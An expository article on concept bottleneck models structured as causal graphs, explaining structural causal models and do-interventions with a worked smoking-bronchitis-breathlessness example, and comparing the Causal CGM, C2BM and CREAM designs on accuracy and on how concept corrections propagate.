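# Concept bottlenecks structured as causal graphs

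## Concept bottlenecks and causal graphs

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts from the input, then predicts the task label, such as a diagnosis or a bird species, from those concepts. A concept is a variable with a meaning people recognise, such as "smoker" or "has a curved bill". In most CBMs, the network predicts each concept from the input without using the others, then uses all of them to predict the label. More recent models arrange the concepts in a directed graph, so that the network computes some concepts from others and a change to one alters those that depend on it. Such a graph can describe how the network works, how the world works, or both, and much of the debate about these models is about which of these it describes.

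### Where perception hands over to prediction

A radiologist who grades the severity of knee arthritis with a neural network might ask whether the network's grade rests on a narrow gap between the bones, or how the grade would change if she told the network that the x-ray shows a bone spur. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) opens with this case because an ordinary network supports neither question. It maps pixels directly to a grade, so she could vary only the pixels. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) points out that fixing the intensity of one pixel does little to reveal whether a classifier that labels a photographed person "doctor" exploits the person's gender.

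Koh and colleagues put the concepts at the point where perception ends and prediction begins. They take an existing network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a training loss that pulls each unit towards the value people have assigned to its concept. The layer splits the network into a perception part g, which maps the input x to k concept values, and a predictor f, which maps those values to the answer:

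ŷ = f(g(x))

f gets information about the x-ray only through the k values, which is why they are called a "bottleneck". Training requires examples with concept labels as well as the task label, but at test time the network takes only x as input. For knees, the concepts were ten graded findings that radiologists use to assign the grade, including joint-space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. For 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

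This placement lets the radiologist correct the network's concepts. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can replace the network's value with the true one and let f recompute the grade. This correction is known as a ground-truth intervention. Two similar designs do not offer the same control. If a network predicts the concepts and the label separately from x, correcting a concept does not change the label. If the predictor receives both x and the concepts, its answer does respond to a correction, but the uncorrected evidence still reaches it through x.

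The bottleneck's effect on accuracy varied by task. When Koh and colleagues trained f and g together, the bottleneck's root mean square error on the knee task was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On birds, the bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the standard network 17.5%.

### The assumptions of a flat bottleneck

A bottleneck in which every concept feeds the label and no concept feeds another is a flat bottleneck. Write X for the input, V = {V₁, …, V_C} for the concepts and Y for the label. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, state the two-stage design as a factorisation:

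P(Y, V | X) = P(Y | V) · P(V | X)

Here P(V | X) is the perception part and P(Y | V) is the predictor. The factorisation requires the concepts to be sufficient, meaning that X gives no further information about Y once V is known. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) makes this condition explicit. A flat bottleneck adds two further assumptions.

One assumption is that the concepts are independent given the input, so P(V | X) is the product P(V₁ | X) · … · P(V_C | X). Smoking and bronchitis can still be correlated across patients, because the predictions for both vary with the scan. But when the scan leaves both uncertain, the network cannot represent any dependence between them. *TRACE* (2026) presents a bottleneck for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment, in which some concepts are measurements of the tumour and others follow from those measurements by a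 fixed rule. A network that predicts each concept separately can output values that contradict each other. The assumption also affects corrections. Chen and Zhao note that a typical CBM overwrites the corrected concept and leaves the other predictions unchanged, although learning that a patient smokes should raise the probability of lung cancer.

The other assumption is that all concepts feed the label directly, Y = f(V₁, …, V_C). The corresponding graph has one arrow from each concept to the label and no others. De Felice and colleagues object that this structure misleads people who read it causally. A flat model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough" treats both concepts alike, as if suppressing the cough could lower the risk of cancer. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes concept graph models as letting some concepts be parents of other concepts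 rather than of the output.

Koh and colleagues anticipated this and did not regard it as a defect. Their example is swelling, which may correlate closely with the grade of arthritis without causing it. Inducing swelling in a patient's knee would not give her osteoarthritis. A bottleneck can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong value for it can still improve the prediction. They also state that their interventions change the concept value inside the model, not the concept in reality. A flat bottleneck is therefore valid as a predictor, but it is a mistake to read its arrows as causes. The mistake is understandable when a doctor receives an explanation in terms of coughs and cigarettes.

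### Structural causal models and the do-operator

For the arrows to be causes, there has to be a formal account of what a cause is. The standard one in this literature is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It contains a set of endogenous variables, the ones the modeller wants to explain, and an equation for each:

V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i stands for the parents of V_i, the other endogenous variables that appear in its equation. U_i is an exogenous variable that represents all the influences on V_i that the model leaves out. The randomness comes from a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph. The graphs here have no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the start. The descendants of V_i are the variables that can be reached from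 it by following the arrows, and its ancestors are the variables from which it can be reached. A concept graph is a graph of this kind whose nodes are the concepts and the label.

The do-operator represents an action, with do(V_i = κ) setting the variable V_i to the constant κ. To work out the effect, one replaces the equation for V_i with this constant and leaves every other equation alone. In the graph, this removes all the arrows into V_i. The descendants of V_i may then change, but its ancestors do not, because nothing that determines them has changed.

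In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

- Observational questions concern what to believe on seeing something, written P(y | x). A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
- Interventional questions concern what happens if someone acts, written P(y | do(x)). If a shop doubles a price, its old sales records cannot settle what customers will do, since earlier price rises may have come about in quite different circumstances.
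- Counterfactual questions concern a case that went one way and might have gone another: was it the aspirin that stopped this headache? Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

Information from a lower level does not in general suffice for a higher one, however much of it there is. The gap between seeing and doing opens when some third variable Z drives both X and Y. Seeing X = x weights the values of Z by how common they are among cases with that x:

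P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Doing x weights them by how common they are overall:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The two formulas differ in a single term, and the case for using the second depends entirely on the graph's assumed arrows. Pearl notes that in this three-variable case the graph has no testable implications.

### Smoking, bronchitis and breathlessness

A chain of three variables makes the differences concrete. Its story comes from a chest clinic that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter imagined in 1988, where, as the documentation of the *asia* data set recounts, smoking is a risk factor for bronchitis and bronchitis can cause shortness of breath. Leave out the clinic's other diseases and the chain is

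S → B → D

with S for smoker, B for bronchitis and D for breathlessness (dyspnoea). Let the probabilities be:

- P(S) = 0.5
- P(B | S) = 0.6 and P(B | not S) = 0.3
- P(D | B) = 0.8 and P(D | not B) = 0.1

Smoking affects breathlessness only through bronchitis. For a patient we know nothing about, P(B) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and P(D) = 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.415. The table gives the probabilities after observing that a variable is true and after setting it to true.

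| | P(S) | P(B) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.415 |
| See S, or do(S = 1) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| See B | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| do(B = 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| See D | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1 |
| do(D = 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |

Seeing bronchitis raises the probability that the patient smokes from 0.5 to 0.30/0.45 = 0.67. Giving someone bronchitis would not make her a smoker, so the do-row leaves S at 0.5. For S, seeing and doing give the same probabilities because S has no parents and therefore no incoming arrows to cut. The reversed chain D → B → S can produce the same joint probabilities, so no amount of observational data on these three variables would show which direction is right. Causal graphs that such data cannot distinguish form a Markov equivalence class.

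Both assumptions of the flat bottleneck lead to errors here that we can calculate. Suppose the input carries no information about smoking or bronchitis. A network that treats the two as independent gives the combination of smoking and bronchitis a probability of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, when it should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Now suppose the label is bronchitis and the concepts are "smoker" and "breathless". For a smoker, the best possible predictor gives bronchitis a probability of 0.92 if she is breathless and 0.25 if she is not. Both numbers are correct as observational probabilities, but someone who reads the arrow from breathlessness to bronchitis as causal will conclude that relieving her breathlessness would protect her from bronchitis, which is the cough fallacy again. In the chain, P(B | S, do(D)) is 0.6 for either value of D.

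Counterfactuals cannot be computed from these five probabilities alone. Suppose a patient has bronchitis and is breathless, and we want to know whether she would be breathless without the bronchitis. The exogenous variable for breathlessness, U_D, is a random number distributed evenly between 0 and 1. In one SCM, a person with bronchitis is breathless if U_D is below 0.8, and a person without it is breathless if U_D is below 0.1. A second SCM has the same rule for people with bronchitis, but a person without it is breathless if U_D is above 0.9. Both SCMs give the same five probabilities and the same table. Because the patient has bronchitis and is breathless, her U_D must be below 0.8. Under the first SCM, the probability that she would still be breathless without bronchitis is therefore 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Under the second, it is zero. This is why Pearl holds that such questions require the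 structural equations, or at least some of their properties, in addition to the graph.

### Causal transparency and causal reliability

The chain describes patients, whereas a concept graph inside a neural network primarily describes the network, and the two descriptions can differ. A model is causally transparent when its graph shows how the model reaches its answer, and causally reliable when the graph agrees with real-world causes.

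De Felice and colleagues show that a transparent model can still be wrong about the world. Their example model predicts a coloured digit's parity, odd or even, from two concepts, the number and the colour. Its graph has an arrow from each concept to parity. The model is transparent because the graph shows that colour directly affects the prediction. But it is wrong about the world, because changing a digit's colour does not change its parity.

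They tested this with images in which all the odd digits were green during training and all the even digits were green at test time. Without intervention, every model they tried, including their own, failed on the test images because the perception networks had learned the correlation between colour and parity. Their model's graph, however, had no link between the two. An automatic search of the training data had proposed one, but a language model reviewed the proposal and removed it. When the researchers replaced the predicted number with the true one, this model got parity right about 90% of the time, the largest gain among the models compared. The better graph kept colour out of the final step but did not improve perception. Parity is also an easy test, because everyone knows the true graph.

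The word "transparent" has no settled use. In the slides for their paper, Dominici and colleagues mark CBMs as causally opaque, whereas De Felice and colleagues call the digit model transparent even though it is a flat bottleneck. The two papers share two authors. The second usage fits the definition above better, because the graph of a flat bottleneck is crude but easy to see from the concepts onwards.

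Dominici and colleagues say they aim only for transparency. In their example, a model predicts heart attacks through the chain lung cancer → smoking → heart attack. It may predict well, although in reality smoking causes lung cancer. Transparency is enough for some purposes. Another model they describe infers income from gender and then uses income to predict the risk of a heart attack. An auditor who can see that path can object to it and cut the link between gender and income. She doesn't need a theory of heart disease, because her question is about the model. Questions about the patient are harder to answer. To explain a prediction by what would happen if a concept changed, *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) requires a reliable model of how the concepts cause one another in the real world. A smoker can't use a graph that reverses the link between smoking and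 cancer to learn whether quitting would prevent a heart attack, even if the network follows that graph transparently.

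## How a network is made to compute along a concept graph

Given a chest x-ray, a flat bottleneck would predict smoking, bronchitis and breathlessness separately. To follow the chain S → B → D instead, a network has to compute bronchitis from smoking and breathlessness from bronchitis. In the example, 60% of smokers have bronchitis, but a network that used only smoking to predict it would make the same prediction for every smoker, even if the x-rays clearly showed which of them were ill. So each node needs both its parents' values and any additional information about that node in the input.

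In a structural causal model, the exogenous variable U_i holds that extra information. A concept network computes it from the input with an encoder, which turns the x-ray into a vector for each node, called the node's exogenous embedding. Dominici and colleagues justify this by arguing that an image contains most of the context that a concept's value depends on, such as the lighting, the background and the position of objects.

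Three designs build on such an encoder: the causal concept graph model (Causal CGM) of Dominici and colleagues, the causally reliable concept bottleneck model (C2BM) of De Felice and colleagues, and the concept reasoning model (CREAM), which Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues proposed in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). All three need training examples with a label for every node. They differ in what a node receives from its parents and in whether someone has to supply the graph.

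### Training before the graph is known

If nobody has supplied a graph, training has to begin with every possible arrow, including both B → D and D → B, so the network would need D to compute B and B to compute D. Causal CGM avoids this loop by giving every node, including the task label, a copy. The copies form one layer and the nodes another, and each node takes its input from the copies of the other nodes. Bronchitis can then depend on the copy of breathlessness, and breathlessness on the copy of bronchitis, without any value depending on itself.

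During training, an x-ray passes through the network in four steps:

1. An encoder computes two vectors for each node j. One, c⁺_j, represents the concept being present and the other, c⁻_j, represents it being absent. Together they make up the node's exogenous embedding.
2. A classifier takes the two vectors and outputs the value of the copy, v′_j, which lies between 0 and 1.
3. The network mixes the two vectors in proportion to that value: e_j = v′_j · c⁺_j + (1 − v′_j) · c⁻_j.
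4. For each node i, a predictor f_i takes the mixed vectors of the other nodes, each multiplied by a weight a_ij, and outputs the value v_i. If a_ij is zero, there is no arrow from j to i.

Suppose the copy of "smoker" has the value 0.8, its "present" vector is (2, 1) and its "absent" vector is (0, 3). The mixed vector is 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 3) = (1.6, 1.4). If someone set the value to 1, the mixed vector would become (2, 1), so a person can switch a concept on or off without changing its "present" and "absent" vectors.

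The mixing comes from concept embedding models (CEMs), flat bottlenecks that represent each concept by a vector. CEMs use vectors because a single number per concept can reduce accuracy when the concepts do not capture everything relevant to the task. A vector can also hold more than the value of its concept, and this seems to matter in Causal CGM. The model's formal definition gives each node its own exogenous embedding as an input, but in Dominici and colleagues' equation for the neural network, f_i takes only the mixed vectors of the parents. In the chain, any sign of bronchitis on the x-ray would then have to reach B inside the vector for "smoker".

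Training minimises the prediction errors of the copies and the nodes, plus a penalty on cycles that pushes the learned weights a_ij towards an acyclic graph. During training, the node predictors take the true labels as inputs instead of the copies' values, so the equation for breathlessness learns from whether patients really had bronchitis. Dominici and colleagues point out that, because each equation learns only from its direct parents, two models trained separately, one on a → b and the other on b → c, can form a longer chain at test time without retraining. In their experiments they also added a small reward for predictions that respond when a randomly chosen concept changes, so some of the model's sensitivity to its concepts comes from this reward rather than from the graph.

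The trained network does not yet compute along a chain. Breathlessness depends on the copy of bronchitis, and that copy came straight from the x-ray without any help from smoking. Dominici and colleagues close the gap with a theorem. Write pa(v_i) for the parents of node i and pa′(v_i) for their copies. For every node that is neither a root (a node without parents) nor the child of a root,

p(v_i | pa′(v_i), u_i) = p(v_i | pa(v_i), u_i)

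The proof works because a copy has the same value as its node by definition, and because the labels supply all the values during training. Both sides of the equation therefore use the same entry in the same table of conditional probabilities. Roots are an exception. They have no parents from which to compute a value, so the network keeps the value of each root's copy, and the root's children use that.

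At test time, the network can unfold the two layers into a chain. It takes the value of S from its copy, uses it to mix the vectors for "smoker", and computes B. It then mixes the vectors for bronchitis using this new value of B instead of the copy, and computes D. If a few weak arrows form a cycle, the network deletes those with the smallest weights until the graph is acyclic.

The theorem assumes that copies and nodes agree, but in practice they may not. For example, the copy of bronchitis might have the value 0.9 while the chain computes 0.6. The predictor for breathlessness learned from true labels, so that part of its training did not prepare it for a parent with the wrong value. Dominici and colleagues tested whether unfolding the graph further during training would help. On a synthetic benchmark with a complete set of concepts, accuracy was 85.0% with one step of unfolding, 83.8% with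 two and 85.0% with three. A single step therefore seems to be enough for training, although the test did not measure how quickly errors build up along a long chain.

### Weights that change with each input

C2BM starts from a finished acyclic graph, which may come from experts or from an automatic procedure, so it has no need of copies. Neural networks predict the roots from their exogenous embeddings. The computation then follows the arrows, and each remaining node is a weighted sum of its parents:

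V_i = Σ_j θ_ij · V_j, where j runs over the parents of i

In C2BM, each node has a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another. It computes the weights θ_ij anew for each input from the node's exogenous embedding U_i, whereas the weights of an ordinary linear model stay fixed after training. The x-ray therefore determines how much each parent's value counts in the sum.

Take the bronchitis node, with invented numbers. To make the arithmetic match the chain, let smoking enter as two values, the probability that the patient smokes and the probability that she does not, each with its own weight:

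P(B) = θ₁ · P(S) + θ₀ · P(not S)

Suppose the network gives P(S) = 0.8 for three patients whose x-rays differ in what they show of the airways.

| X-ray | θ₁ | θ₀ | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 |
| Thickened airway walls | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 |
| Clear airways | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18 |

For the first patient, the hypernetwork has no evidence to use and outputs the conditional probabilities of the chain, so the sum follows ordinary probability theory. For the second, the evidence of disease raises both weights. Her value for bronchitis then goes into the equation for breathlessness. If the weights in that equation are 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.70.

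The difference between the two weights shows a doctor how much smoking matters to each prediction. It is 30 percentage points for the first patient, 20 for the second and 10 for the third. Each equation is linear, but the weights vary with the x-ray, so the relation between smoking and bronchitis across patients can take almost any form. De Felice and colleagues prove that a C2BM can approximate any function whatever its graph, but they do not claim that it recovers the true structural equations.

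The drawback of this flexibility is that the hypernetwork that chooses the weights is as opaque as any other neural network. "Smoking added 20 points" describes one sum exactly, but it doesn't explain how the weights were chosen. If the hypernetwork set both weights to 0.95, the arrow from smoking to bronchitis would remain in the graph but make no difference to the prediction.

### Cutting the forbidden connections

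CREAM enforces the graph by removing connections between layers. A pretrained backbone, which no longer changes, turns the image into a list of numbers. A learned linear layer then divides these among the concepts, so that each concept has its own exogenous embedding z. In an ordinary layer, every concept would depend on every embedding. CREAM multiplies the weights of the layer by a mask of zeros and ones. For the chain, with one number per embedding, the mask is:

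| Concept to compute | z_S | z_B | z_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bronchitis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Breathlessness | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The layer computes (W ⊙ M)z + b, where W holds the weights, M is the mask, b holds the constants, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A zero in the mask removes a connection, and training cannot restore it. If each embedding has several numbers, each column of the mask is repeated for every number. If the block has several layers, each has its own mask, and together the masks block every path from a forbidden embedding to a concept.

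Unlike the other designs, CREAM predicts bronchitis from the embedding of "smoker" rather than from the value predicted for it (second row). In a structural causal model, U_S affects breathlessness through bronchitis, but in CREAM z_S has no effect on breathlessness, because smoking is a grandparent and not a parent (third row). Correcting the value of "smoker" also doesn't automatically change bronchitis, because the network would first have to work backwards to an embedding that fits the corrected value.

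In exchange, CREAM accepts graphs that the other two designs cannot use. It computes all concepts at once from the embeddings, so the graph does not have to put them in order, and two concepts can have arrows to each other. For photographs of birds, Kalampalikis and colleagues assume that the colours of a bird's body parts go together, but they do not know which influences which, so they connect the colour concepts in both directions. Such a graph has cycles, and its arrows do not represent causal claims. They describe causality as a guiding analogy for their design and do not aim for causal consistency.

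A second mask connects concepts to labels, and here the label does depend on the predicted values. For a data set of clothing images, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. The class T-shirt depends only on "tops", whereas a flat bottleneck would use every concept. CREAM can also have a side channel that carries information from the image to the label, bypassing the concepts.

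### Concepts that exclude one another

Data sets often split one property into several yes-or-no concepts. In the bird data, "tail colour" becomes eleven concepts, at most one of which should be true. Causal CGM predicts a separate probability for each concept, so its output layer can give both "red tail" and "blue tail" a probability of 0.9. With arrows between the colours, the model could learn to avoid this. But exclusion is mutual, and an acyclic graph allows arrows in only one direction between two concepts. A designer would therefore have to put the eleven colours in an arbitrary order and draw an arrow from each to all the later ones, which makes 55 arrows for a single property.

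CREAM handles mutually exclusive concepts with a softmax, a function that turns a group of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the clothing data, the seasons summer, winter and mild form one group. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Separate yes-or-no predictions from the same scores would be 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The softmax thus links the seasons even though no arrow joins them. The 112 bird concepts fall into 27 such groups.

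Kalampalikis and colleagues say that no earlier design handles exclusive concepts explicitly. This is true of exclusion between separate nodes, but De Felice and colleagues allow a concept in C2BM to have more than two values, so tail colour could be one node with eleven values. The softmax enforces exclusion only within a group. It prevents "tops" and "shoes" from both being likely because they belong to the same group. Nothing in the hierarchy is both "tops" and "goods", but these concepts belong to different groups, so only the learned weights discourage the combination.

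### What a reader can inspect

| | Causal CGM | C2BM | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Learned in training or supplied; acyclic | Supplied; acyclic | Supplied; arrows may run both ways |
| What a node takes from its parents | Vectors mixed according to the parents' values | The parents' values | The parents' exogenous embeddings |
| What a reader can see besides the graph | Approximate logical rules | The weights for the input at hand | Which concepts each label uses |
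| Exclusive concepts | No special treatment | Can form one node with several values | Softmax over each group |

Dominici and colleagues obtain the rules in the first column by listing every combination of a node's parent values and noting which prediction the model makes most often for each on the training data. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled facial attributes, one rule is that a person wears heavy makeup if she is smiling and has high cheekbones. An auditor can see from this rule that the model makes a dubious inference. But the rule for "mouth slightly open" is "false", because no combination of parent values makes "true" the usual prediction. The model may still predict an open mouth for a particular photograph, because the exogenous embeddings, which the rules leave out, can override the usual prediction.

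The CelebA graph also depended on how the model obtained it. Causal CGM predicted lipstick from attractiveness when it learned the graph during training, but predicted attractiveness from lipstick when it received a graph from a causal discovery algorithm. Dominici and colleagues regard such variation as harmless because each graph describes a different model and a user can compare the models and pick a fair one.

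A missing arrow is in some ways more informative than one that is present, because it guarantees that one concept does not enter another's equation. But each exogenous embedding comes from the whole image, so a node with no arrow from "smoker" can still respond to signs of smoking captured in its own embedding.

### Accuracy against opaque and flat networks

Dominici and colleagues report that Causal CGM has an accuracy of 78.2% on CelebA, against 79.6% for an opaque network, averaged over twelve attributes including the task label, gender. De Felice and colleagues report 74.7% for C2BM on the same photographs, against 75.0%, but they measure accuracy on only one attribute, "mouth slightly open". Each model should therefore be compared only with the baselines in its own paper.

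Causal CGM scored slightly below its baselines on faces, where the flat CBM reached 79.0% and the CEM 79.2%. Dominici and colleagues wanted to stay within about one point of competing models, and the gap to the opaque network was 1.3 points. An average over twelve attributes can also hide an uneven loss, since a 12-point drop on one attribute would lower the average by only one point. On a small synthetic data set with four variables, the gap to the opaque network was 1.9 points, and on images of simple shapes it was 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Causal CGM scored 93.3%, behind the opaque network's 94.9% but ahead of both flat models, which scored about 92%.

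C2BM's advantage over the CBM probably comes from its embeddings rather than its graph. C2BM beat a CBM with a linear predictor by 3.7 points on CelebA and by 3.9 points (80.5% against 76.6%) on chest x-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung. The CEM, which uses embeddings but is flat like the CBM, scored 74.7% on CelebA and 80.1% on the x-rays. On bird photographs, C2BM reached 58.1%, two points above the CEM and two below the opaque network.

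The opaque baselines in the two papers also differ. Dominici and colleagues trained theirs to predict the concepts as well as the task, while De Felice and colleagues used the task alone. That may explain why every concept model beat the De Felice baseline by more than two points at telling odd from even coloured digits. On some of their other data sets, the models scored nearly the same. For example, all six scored between 70.7% and 71.4% on data sampled from the chest-clinic network.

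Kalampalikis and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they ran all three designs on the same backbones. The table below covers two tasks. The first is to identify an item of clothing, with eleven concepts that together determine the answer, and the second is to tell whether a person in CelebA is smiling, with seven facial attributes as concepts. The CREAM figures are for the version without a side channel, so the label depends only on the concepts.

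| Accuracy (%) | Clothing, task | Clothing, concepts | Smiling, task | Smiling, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 92.7 | – | 78.5 | – |
| Flat CBM | 92.0 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| Causal CGM, supplied graph | 90.3 | 97.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Causal CGM, discovered graph | 67.9 | 90.5 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| C2BM | 92.0 | 98.1 | 76.2 | 78.9 |
| CREAM | 92.3 | 97.5 | 80.7 | 78.5 |

No design wins on both data sets. Causal CGM did best on faces and worst on clothing, while C2BM matched the flat CBM on clothing and fell behind every other model on faces. The comparison favours CREAM somewhat, because Kalampalikis and colleagues tuned it for each data set but ran the other models in the configurations their designers proposed. The largest difference in the table is between supplying Causal CGM with a graph and having it discover one. It identified clothing about as well as the other designs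 when the graph was supplied. When it had to discover the graph, it lost 22 points on clothing and its results varied widely between runs, although discovering the graph did not hurt its results on faces.

Only CREAM has a result for the full set of 112 bird concepts, because C2BM could not use the two-way arrows in the bird graph and Causal CGM was too slow. CREAM named the right species out of 200 in 71.1% of photographs, compared with 73.8% for the flat CBM and 74.9% for the opaque network, although it predicted the concepts better than the flat CBM did (85.7% against 80.9%). On clothing, CREAM took 1.8 times as long to train as a flat CBM, and C2BM took 15 times as long. Causal CGM with a supplied graph took 8 times as long and used 41 times the memory. Dominici and colleagues describe the extra computation for Causal CGM as small, growing at most with the square of the number of concepts,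 and they trained it on CIFAR-10 with well over a hundred concepts. The slowness that Kalampalikis and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the implementation, which in their tests could run only on an ordinary processor and not on a graphics card.

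## How correcting one concept changes the others

Suppose a doctor uses a network built on the chain S → B → D, and the x-ray gives no information about the three variables. The network gives bronchitis a probability of 0.45 and breathlessness a probability of 0.415. The doctor knows that her patient smokes, so she corrects the concept "smoker" to true.

A flat bottleneck overwrites smoking (S) and leaves bronchitis (B) at 0.45. If the label is breathlessness (D), its predicted probability doesn't change either, because smoking affects breathlessness only through bronchitis, and a good predictor doesn't use S once it has B. A network that computes along the graph puts the new value of S into the equation for B, which gives P(B) = 0.6 and P(D) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

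Now suppose the doctor doesn't know whether the patient smokes, but examines him and corrects bronchitis to true. The probability of breathlessness rises to 0.8 in either network. A network that computes along the graph recomputes only the descendants of B, so the probability of smoking stays at 0.5, as it does under do(B = 1). A network that conditions on the correction uses it as evidence about smoking and raises that probability to 0.67.

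| Update rule | P(B) after correcting S | P(D) after correcting S | P(S) after correcting B | P(D) after correcting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite only (flat) | 0.45 | 0.415 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Recompute descendants (do-intervention) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Condition | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

In C2BM, the size of the update also depends on the x-ray, because the x-ray determines the weights in each equation. The three patients described earlier each had a predicted probability of smoking of 0.8. Confirming that they smoke raises the predicted probability of bronchitis from 0.54 to 0.60 for the first patient, from 0.86 to 0.90 for the second and from 0.18 to 0.20 for the third.

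### Evidence and action

De Felice and colleagues call corrections a special case of do-interventions, in which the chosen value is the true one. This accurately describes what C2BM computes, since it overwrites the concept, skips the equation that would have produced it, and recomputes everything downstream.

A do-intervention is a poor description of what the doctor has learned, though, because she has found out that the patient has bronchitis, not caused it. In the example, bronchitis is twice as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so the probability that he smokes should rise to 0.67. A do-intervention discards this information by design, because setting a variable gives no evidence about its usual causes.

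The lost information matters for predicting breathlessness if smoking also affects breathlessness directly, which it doesn't in the plain chain. Suppose that among people with bronchitis, 90% of smokers and 60% of non-smokers are breathless. For a patient found to have bronchitis, the probability of breathlessness is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.80. The do-intervention keeps the probability of smoking at 0.5 and gives 0.75.

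The loss is larger when the corrected concept is an effect of the label. If the task is to predict bronchitis and the doctor reports that the patient is breathless, conditioning raises the probability of bronchitis from 0.45 to 0.87. A do-intervention leaves it at 0.45. C2BM avoids this case by keeping only the label's ancestors, so De Felice and colleagues drop the concept "x-ray anomalies" from their version of the chest clinic, where the task is to predict breathlessness. But an abnormal x-ray makes lung cancer or tuberculosis more likely, and both can cause breathlessness, so a doctor who could report it would improve the prediction.

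The two rules agree when the doctor already knows all the parents of the concept she corrects, provided that the graph is right and has no hidden common causes. Once she knows that the patient smokes, she learns nothing more about his smoking from finding out that he has bronchitis. The order of corrections therefore matters. Chen and Zhao correct concepts in order of their longest path from a root, so every parent comes before its children. De Felice and colleagues also work from the top of the graph down, and they regard this as the only policy that matches real causes and effects. In such experiments the two rules give nearly the same results. A radiologist, however, is more likely to spot a misread finding than to know the patient's habits, and would often start in the middle of the graph.

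Another advantage of conditioning for corrections is that the arrows don't have to point the right way. Conditioning on smoking also gives 0.6 for bronchitis in the reversed chain D → B → S, which observational data cannot distinguish from the original. Recomputing descendants along the reversed chain would change nothing, since smoking has no descendants there.

Do-interventions are right for questions about actions, such as how likely the patient would be to stay breathless if a treatment removed his bronchitis. They are also right when something outside the graph fixed the value. For example, if a randomised trial assigned a patient a drug, his taking it is no evidence about his earlier health.

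Auditors may also want to ignore a concept's causes. De Felice and colleagues set up a fictional hiring task on CelebA in which a biased manager counts attractive applicants as "qualified". Whether someone "should be hired" depends on "qualified" and on having a pointy nose. The researchers then fixed "qualified" by a do-intervention and measured how much attractiveness still changed the hiring prediction. In C2BM the effect fell to zero, because attractiveness could affect the prediction only through "qualified". In the flat CBM with a linear predictor, attractiveness also feeds the label directly, and its effect rose from 12.3% to 21.9%. Conditioning on "qualified" would not suit this test, since learning that someone is "qualified" is evidence that the manager finds them attractive.

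### Updating by conditioning

An autoregressive CBM, which Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and all the concepts before it:

P(V | X) = P(V₁ | X) · P(V₂ | X, V₁) · P(V₃ | X, V₁, V₂) · …

If smoking comes before bronchitis in the model, the network recomputes bronchitis after a correction to smoking. To update smoking after a correction to bronchitis, the model uses sampling. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) identifies the method as importance-weighted Markov chain Monte Carlo.

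In the example, drawing 1,000 values for smoking from the network's prediction gives about 500 smokers and 500 non-smokers. Each draw then gets a weight equal to the probability of bronchitis given its smoking value, which is 0.6 for smokers and 0.3 for non-smokers. The weights add up to about 300 for smokers and 150 for non-smokers, so the weighted share of smokers is 300/450 = 0.67. The concepts don't have to be in causal order, because any order can represent the same joint distribution.

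Sampling of this kind is slow. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace it with a formula. Their stochastic CBM works with logits. A logit is the logarithm of a probability's odds, so that 0.5 has the logit 0 and 0.95 has the logit 2.94. For each image, the network predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits η of all the concepts:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

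The vector μ holds the mean logits and the matrix Σ their variances and covariances. Write K for the concepts that someone has corrected, R for the rest, and η′_K for the logits assigned to the corrected concepts. The remaining logits then follow a normal distribution with

mean = μ_R + Σ_RK Σ_KK⁻¹ (η′_K − μ_K)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RK Σ_KK⁻¹ Σ_KR

The first formula moves each remaining concept in proportion to how far the corrected concepts moved and how strongly that concept varies with them. The second reduces the uncertainty about the remaining concepts.

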